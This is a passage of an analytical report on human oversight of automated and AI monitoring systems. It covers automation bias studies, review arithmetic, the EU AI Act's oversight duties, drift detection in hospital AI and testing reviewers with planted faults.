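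*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts are susceptible too. The AutoCAMS results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18 percent of the trained students still overlooked each miss, but they also show that the right training can make some errors much less common. Instructions alone have worked less well. In Skitka's flying task, a general order to verify had no significant effect, though students who learned about commission errors made fewer of those errors.

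It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested students in the same session as the training. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people had worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected people more than good experience with the aid did. That suggests a few failures in training could outweigh a long run of successes. But in the experiment with the AI coding agent, participants rarely caught a silent defect if the agent had completed a task correctly since the last visible failure. Operators who see a real failure once in several years would probably need to repeat the training.

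The training also takes up attention. Students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for the others. Their aid had missed a fifth of the faults during practice. If the real aid misses one fault in a thousand, operators trained this way may check far more than they need to, at least until they learn from experience how rarely it fails. Trainers can reduce this problem by telling operators the real failure rate as well as showing them what a failure looks like.

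### Checking an independent source before acting

A procedure can require operators to check a report against another source before they act on it, but that source must not depend on the first. On the Lion Air flight before the first 737 MAX crash, the captain made this kind of check by comparing both pilots' instruments with the standby set.

The process keeps changing while operators check an alarm. If a slipped inlet valve is raising a tank's level by a millimetre a second, the water rises another 12 centimetres during a two-minute check. An engineer could allow for this by setting the alarm 12 centimetres lower, but that would cause more false alarms, which operators would also have to check. Where even a short delay is dangerous, operators should act first and check afterwards, as airline crews do with collision-avoidance alerts.

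Frequent checking is more worthwhile when each check is quicker. For the gauge that fails once in 100 hours, the best interval between one-minute checks was two hours. If placing the flow readings beside the level trace cuts a check to 15 seconds, the same formula gives a best interval of one hour. The operator would then find a fault after half an hour on average instead of an hour, and would spend six minutes a day checking instead of 12.

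People can keep checking reliable automation if the raw data are easy to reach. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey) tested 36 people, 35 of them students, in a simulated chemical plant where two clicks revealed the readings behind each automated decision. Each click also extended the time limit by three seconds. People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 decisions (78 percent), even though they had two other tasks and the automation never made a mistake. Their checking did not decline over the 48 minutes, but people who believed they shared the job with a partner checked less. The results suggest that complacency is not inevitable, although a short laboratory session can't show what operators would do after months without finding an error.

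Opening the right reading is only part of a check. Some AutoCAMS students opened all the evidence against a wrong diagnosis and still accepted it. They would have passed a procedure that only requires operators to look or to tick a box.

A better procedure might require operators to state what the second source should show before they look at it. The tank's operator would say "if the level is really rising, inflow should exceed outflow" and then read the two meters. The crew at Perpignan had a list of speeds they could have used this way, but did not call them out. The procedure commits the operator to a specific reading that can turn out to be wrong, unlike asking people for their own diagnosis before they see the machine's, which did not help in the heart-sound experiment. It would take longer than a glance, and researchers would need to test whether it prevents people from looking at a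 reading without noticing what it shows.

### How nuclear operators monitor their plants

Experienced operators also develop their own methods. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, studied how operators monitored two nuclear plants during normal operation. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, adds that both plants were in Canada, and that one had an older control room with mostly hard-wired instruments while the other had somewhat more computer technology.

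Mumaw and colleagues found that monitoring a plant was unlike a typical vigilance experiment, because the control rooms were full of changing indications and most of the changes meant nothing. The operators' main difficulty was deciding which changes to investigate. The researchers therefore describe monitoring as active problem-solving, guided by what the operator knows about the plant.

Operators at both plants changed their displays to make this easier. They reduced meaningless changes, made important information stand out, and created information the designers had not provided. Roth calls this "finishing the design". For example, an operator who expected the tank level to stay at 2.0 metres overnight might set a temporary alarm at 2.1 metres. If the level rose by one millimetre per second, this alarm would sound after 100 seconds instead of 500, leaving over six minutes to compare the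 flow meters before the normal alarm was due.

These studies are valuable because they observed trained operators doing their ordinary work, but they did not measure whether the operators' methods helped them catch more faulty readings. The methods also depend on knowledge that a new operator may lack, and a change that helps one operator can mislead the next. For example, if a night-shift operator forgets to remove a temporary alarm, it may sound during a planned filling the next morning, and the day shift will have to work out why.

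## How much can human oversight of AI-driven monitoring be relied on?

Organisations that use AI-driven monitors often say that a person checks the results. The value of this assurance depends on how many of the monitor's errors the person catches, how many of its correct reports they reject, and what would have happened without the person or without the AI.

### What counts as success

One standard for success is that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Otherwise, the reviewer costs money and adds nothing. Another is that they do at least as well as a person without AI. Otherwise, introducing the AI has made things worse. A person and an AI can meet one standard and fail the other. In the face-matching experiment, people did better with the AI than without it, but much worse than the AI alone. In most of the heart-sound experiment, participants did better than the failing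 AI but worse than people working without it.

Suppose 100 real events occur and an AI monitor misses five. A reviewer who looks at every case catches 40 percent of the misses, or two events. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 2 percent of the AI's 95 correct detections, or 1.9 events. Together they detect 95.1 events instead of 95, so the review adds almost nothing, even though the reviewer can point to two events that the AI missed. The table shows results for other numbers.

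| AI's misses | Misses the reviewer catches | Correct detections the reviewer overturns | Detected by the AI alone | Detected after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 2% | 95 | 95.1 |
| 20 | 40% | 2% | 80 | 86.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 99 | 97.4 |
| 5 | 80% | 2% | 95 | 97.1 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.5% | 95 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 95 | 92.3 |

The same reviewer raises a poor AI's detections by 6.4 and lowers an excellent AI's by 1.6, so an organisation that upgrades its AI may also need to change how people review its output. For example, it could let reviewers add events but not cancel the AI's detections. That would keep the two events reviewers add and lose none of the AI's, but reviewers could no longer remove false alarms.

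The main reason for having a reviewer is often to dismiss false alarms. Suppose the 100 events occur among 100,000 cases, and the AI raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the normal cases. It produces 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are true. A reviewer who dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms and 2 percent of the true ones removes about 1,800 false alarms and 1.9 real events, which raises the share of alarms that are true from 4.5 to 32 percent. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile unless a missed event is more than about 950 times as bad as a false alarm. For the tank, where a missed overfill was 1,800 times as bad, the review would do more harm than good.

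A reviewer who sees only the alarms can't catch any events the AI missed. To find those, the reviewer would also have to check the 97,907 cases in which the AI raised no alarm. At 30 seconds a case, checking the alarms takes about 17 hours, and checking the remaining cases would take about 816 hours. In practice, most human review of a busy monitor therefore protects people from false alarms but does little about missed events.

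### What an overseer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for deciding whether a person can oversee an AI system. They define oversight as an organisation deliberately assigning people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they judge it by how much it reduces harm. The least demanding form is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding form is synergy, where the person rejects bad outputs and accepts good ones so reliably that the pair outperforms either alone.

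In this framework, monitoring is a signal detection task. The relevant evidence must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The evidence was unavailable to the 737 MAX pilots, who could not see the two conflicting sensor readings. The principal in the gun-alert case had the cancellation on a phone but did not notice it. The operators at Three Mile Island read the high pipe temperature but explained it away.

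An overseer who recognises an error also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act on it. There must be enough time to act, and the action must not cause a worse problem. For example, switching off a faulty patient monitor is a poor remedy if nobody is watching the patient.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes a case where overseers had difficulty overriding an automated system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

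The framework grew out of a week-long seminar in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes an argument by Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that meeting these conditions amounts to being morally responsible for the outcome and having the right intentions. If so, an organisation can't fairly blame an overseer for a failure they had no means of knowing about or preventing. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes do this, and that such arrangements create an illusion of control.

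Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer might track the AI's performance across many patients and retrain it when performance declines. In compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer might use reports from patients to require that retraining. The seminar report also includes Motahhare Eslami's description of how ordinary users informally investigate and publicise failures that expert audits often miss.

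Gaube and colleagues tried out the framework by turning it into a template and applying it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other, as some pairs did in the cross-checking experiment. The template can therefore expose a badly designed arrangement on paper, but Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

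### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current legal text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
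- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

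The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk as the Act defines it. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

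None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, and medical devices and machinery among the regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards on how companies can comply. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

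Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate or maximum rate of wrongly rejected reports. On automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts this duty on providers and so neglects the design and working conditions that also cause the bias. They also consider the duty hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish whether an overseer was aware of the bias.

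Awareness helps somewhat, but in Skitka's flying task it reduced commission errors and not omission errors. A warning in the manual may therefore satisfy the clause but leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Safeguard or excuse?

Supporters of mandatory oversight argue that testing and technical safeguards always leave some risk. An AI may encounter a situation its developers did not anticipate, and someone must then be able to recognise the failure and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. The argument is strongest where the overseer has independent evidence and time to use it, like the factory workers who could compare each circuit board with a picture of a faultless one.

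*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms that governments use for purposes such as assessing defendants before trial or deciding who receives welfare benefits. Green concludes that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm, because they give governments a false sense of security and make flawed algorithms look acceptable. They also let the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

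The earlier arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose an agency's staff, working alone, detect 90 of 100 events, and the agency is considering an AI that detects 80. It would probably reject the AI as a replacement, but it might accept it with a human reviewer, who would raise the figure to 86.4. Supporters of oversight and Green disagree mainly about whether to compare this result with the AI alone, which detects 6.4 fewer events, or with people alone, who detect 3.6 more. Even a weak reviewer may help if the agency will use the AI anyway, but having one doesn't justify introducing the AI.

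Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but only under a process he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it could delay a system that would outperform the people now doing the job. Green's examples involve contested judgements about individuals. Oversight of a leak detector is usually easier to test, because somebody can find out whether there was a leak.

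The EDPS takes a position between these two. It regards human oversight as one of several necessary protections, but rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a defective system. It also holds that a decision can still be automated even if a person formally makes it. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were operating by itself.

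The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, as evidence of heavy reliance. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the officers may have approved the recommendations without thinking, or VioGén may have been right about that often. The EDPS also cites a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, which is more informative because it varied the quality of the AI. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not.

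### Detecting drift from pooled records

Individual reviewers can't easily notice that an AI is gradually getting worse. In the heart-sound study, most participants didn't mention the decline even when it was extreme. Schlicker and colleagues call for organisations to specify the goals and processes of oversight. One way to do this is to have reviewers judge individual cases and make the organisation responsible for detecting drift, using statistics from many reviewers.

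Suppose an AI's accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls from 95 to 85 percent, and it works with doctors who are right 75 percent of the time and make mistakes independently of it. The doctors will disagree with it on 27.5 percent of cases before the decline and 32.5 percent afterwards. A doctor who sees 40 cases can expect 11 disagreements before and 13 after, a difference well within normal variation. A hospital that pools 2,000 cases can expect 550 before and 650 after, and chance typically moves the count by about 20, so the hospital can detect the decline without knowing the right answer in any case.

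In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested such a system at two NHS trusts, using past chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. The system tracked the AI's input images, its findings, and how often human readers agreed with it.

At the first trust, the method flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual. Luis and colleagues attribute 90 percent of these to real quality problems, such as poor positioning or medical devices in the image. The number flagged is not very informative, because the method set the threshold so that roughly the most unusual tenth of images would exceed it.

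The software estimated how likely the AI was to report each abnormality, given the patient's age and sex. It then charted a running total of the evidence that the odds of a report had doubled or halved. Reporting of most abnormalities appeared stable, but the software signaled drift for four across the two products. Each chart had about a 5 percent chance of a false signal, so 20 charts would produce one on average even if nothing had changed. Nobody had introduced a known drift, so the study can't show whether the four signals were correct or whether the software missed other drifts.

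Four readers at each trust also reviewed AI results in ten sessions over three months. At the first trust, agreement with the AI stayed roughly level. At the second, it rose from about 71 percent in the first session to 83 percent in the tenth, as estimated by the fitted model. The increase could reflect growing automation bias, or the readers may have learned when the AI was right. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent record of the correct answers. The readers at the second trust were also less experienced and did the reviews alongside their normal duties.

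Rising agreement can also hide a failing AI from the hospital. In the example with 2,000 cases, if doctors accepted the AI's answer in just 15 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it, the number of recorded disagreements would fall from 650 to about 550, the same as for an AI that had not declined. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors record their own judgement of some cases before they see the AI's answer. Judging first did not improve decisions in the heart-sound experiment, but it would still measure disagreement more accurately.

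Monitoring systems can fail too. At the second trust, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it, so they could analyse the images and findings from only one site. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform, which is another reason for an independent trial.

Statistical monitoring also has to measure what matters to operators. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose predictive value fell over time while its false positives increased. According to the paper, an organisation that measures only how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones may overlook changes in workload and delays.

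### What a filter can hide

Monitoring software can produce more findings than people have time to read, so organisations use other software to choose which ones people see. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on a multi-step AI agent system meant to check accounting documents. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings over 220 runs. Fixed rules then graded the findings by severity, sent 243 to people for investigation and left the rest to automated tracking, which reduced the human workload by a factor of 43.

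Only 23 of the 243 findings reflected the behaviour of the AI system itself. The other 220 came from one mistake in the test software, which had counted hidden files as documents, so in every run the monitor reported that half the documents were missing.

More importantly, the low-severity findings showed that the AI system was reading every document as an invoice, even bank statements and shipping papers. One monitor detected this fault 10,057 times, but the rules classed each instance as minor and none went to a person. Boston and colleagues knew about the fault and recognised it in the totals. An operator who saw only the 243 selected findings might never have learned of it. A rule that grades each finding separately can easily miss a fault that is serious because it is widespread, so people also need to see how many findings of each kind were filtered out.

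Some errors never reached the filter. The researchers had planted one accounting error in each of 100 sets of documents, but the monitors' findings looked the same for these sets as for clean ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that the basic faults masked the planted errors and that developers should fix those faults first. This is reasonable for this system, but it also means the study did not test whether the rules would forward a real accounting error.

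An organisation can check a filter by having people examine a random sample of what it discards. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes this for AI that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. The sample has to be large. If about 102 of the 10,210 discarded findings (1 percent) were serious, a random sample of 300 would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing none of them.

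Random samples are even less useful for rare events. In the earlier example, the AI missed five events among 97,907 silent cases, and a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in 20 chance of including any of them. Sampling more heavily where the AI's confidence is low would help, but not with events it missed with high confidence. The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after the decision has taken effect, when the harm may already have occurred.

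### Testing oversight with planted faults

An organisation can learn more by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers catch. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a system used in X-ray security screening that inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed one. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people attentive, but an organisation can also use the system's records to calculate a catch rate.

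To test how well people oversee an AI, an organisation has to plant errors in the AI's reports as well as events in the images. It might show reviewers a real threat that the AI appears to have cleared, and a harmless bag that it appears to have flagged. It also has to include many correct reports to measure how often reviewers reject them.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch ten of 25 planted misses, the estimated catch rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. In the first example, the review helped only if the reviewer overturned fewer than about 2.1 percent of correct detections. A test with 500 correct detections could not reliably distinguish an overturn rate of 2 percent, just under that limit, from one of 3 percent.

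Planted faults can also make reviewers look better than they are. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so a catch rate measured with a fault in every 20 cases probably overstates performance when real faults occur once in 10,000. Planting one fault in every 200 cases would be more realistic, but collecting 100 results would then take 20,000 cases. Planted faults must be hard to recognise as tests, and the organisation needs a reliable way to withdraw them before anyone acts on them.

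A trial should compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same kinds of cases. It should report results separately for cases where the AI does well and cases where it does badly, because a single average can hide harm like that in the nursing experiment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that researchers can count both the right answers clinicians abandon and the wrong ones they correct.

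The trial should also include how people collect the evidence. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8 percent of the time before they saw the AI's answer and 69.2 percent afterwards. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on who did the scan. These figures are rough because there were only five patients, but a test that gave everyone the same stored images would have missed this variation between operators.

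Finally, a test has to continue until somebody acts on the report or everyone has stood down. Measuring only the reviewers' decisions would have missed the failure in the Baltimore County gun-alert case, where the police came even though the reviewers had cancelled the false alert within two minutes.
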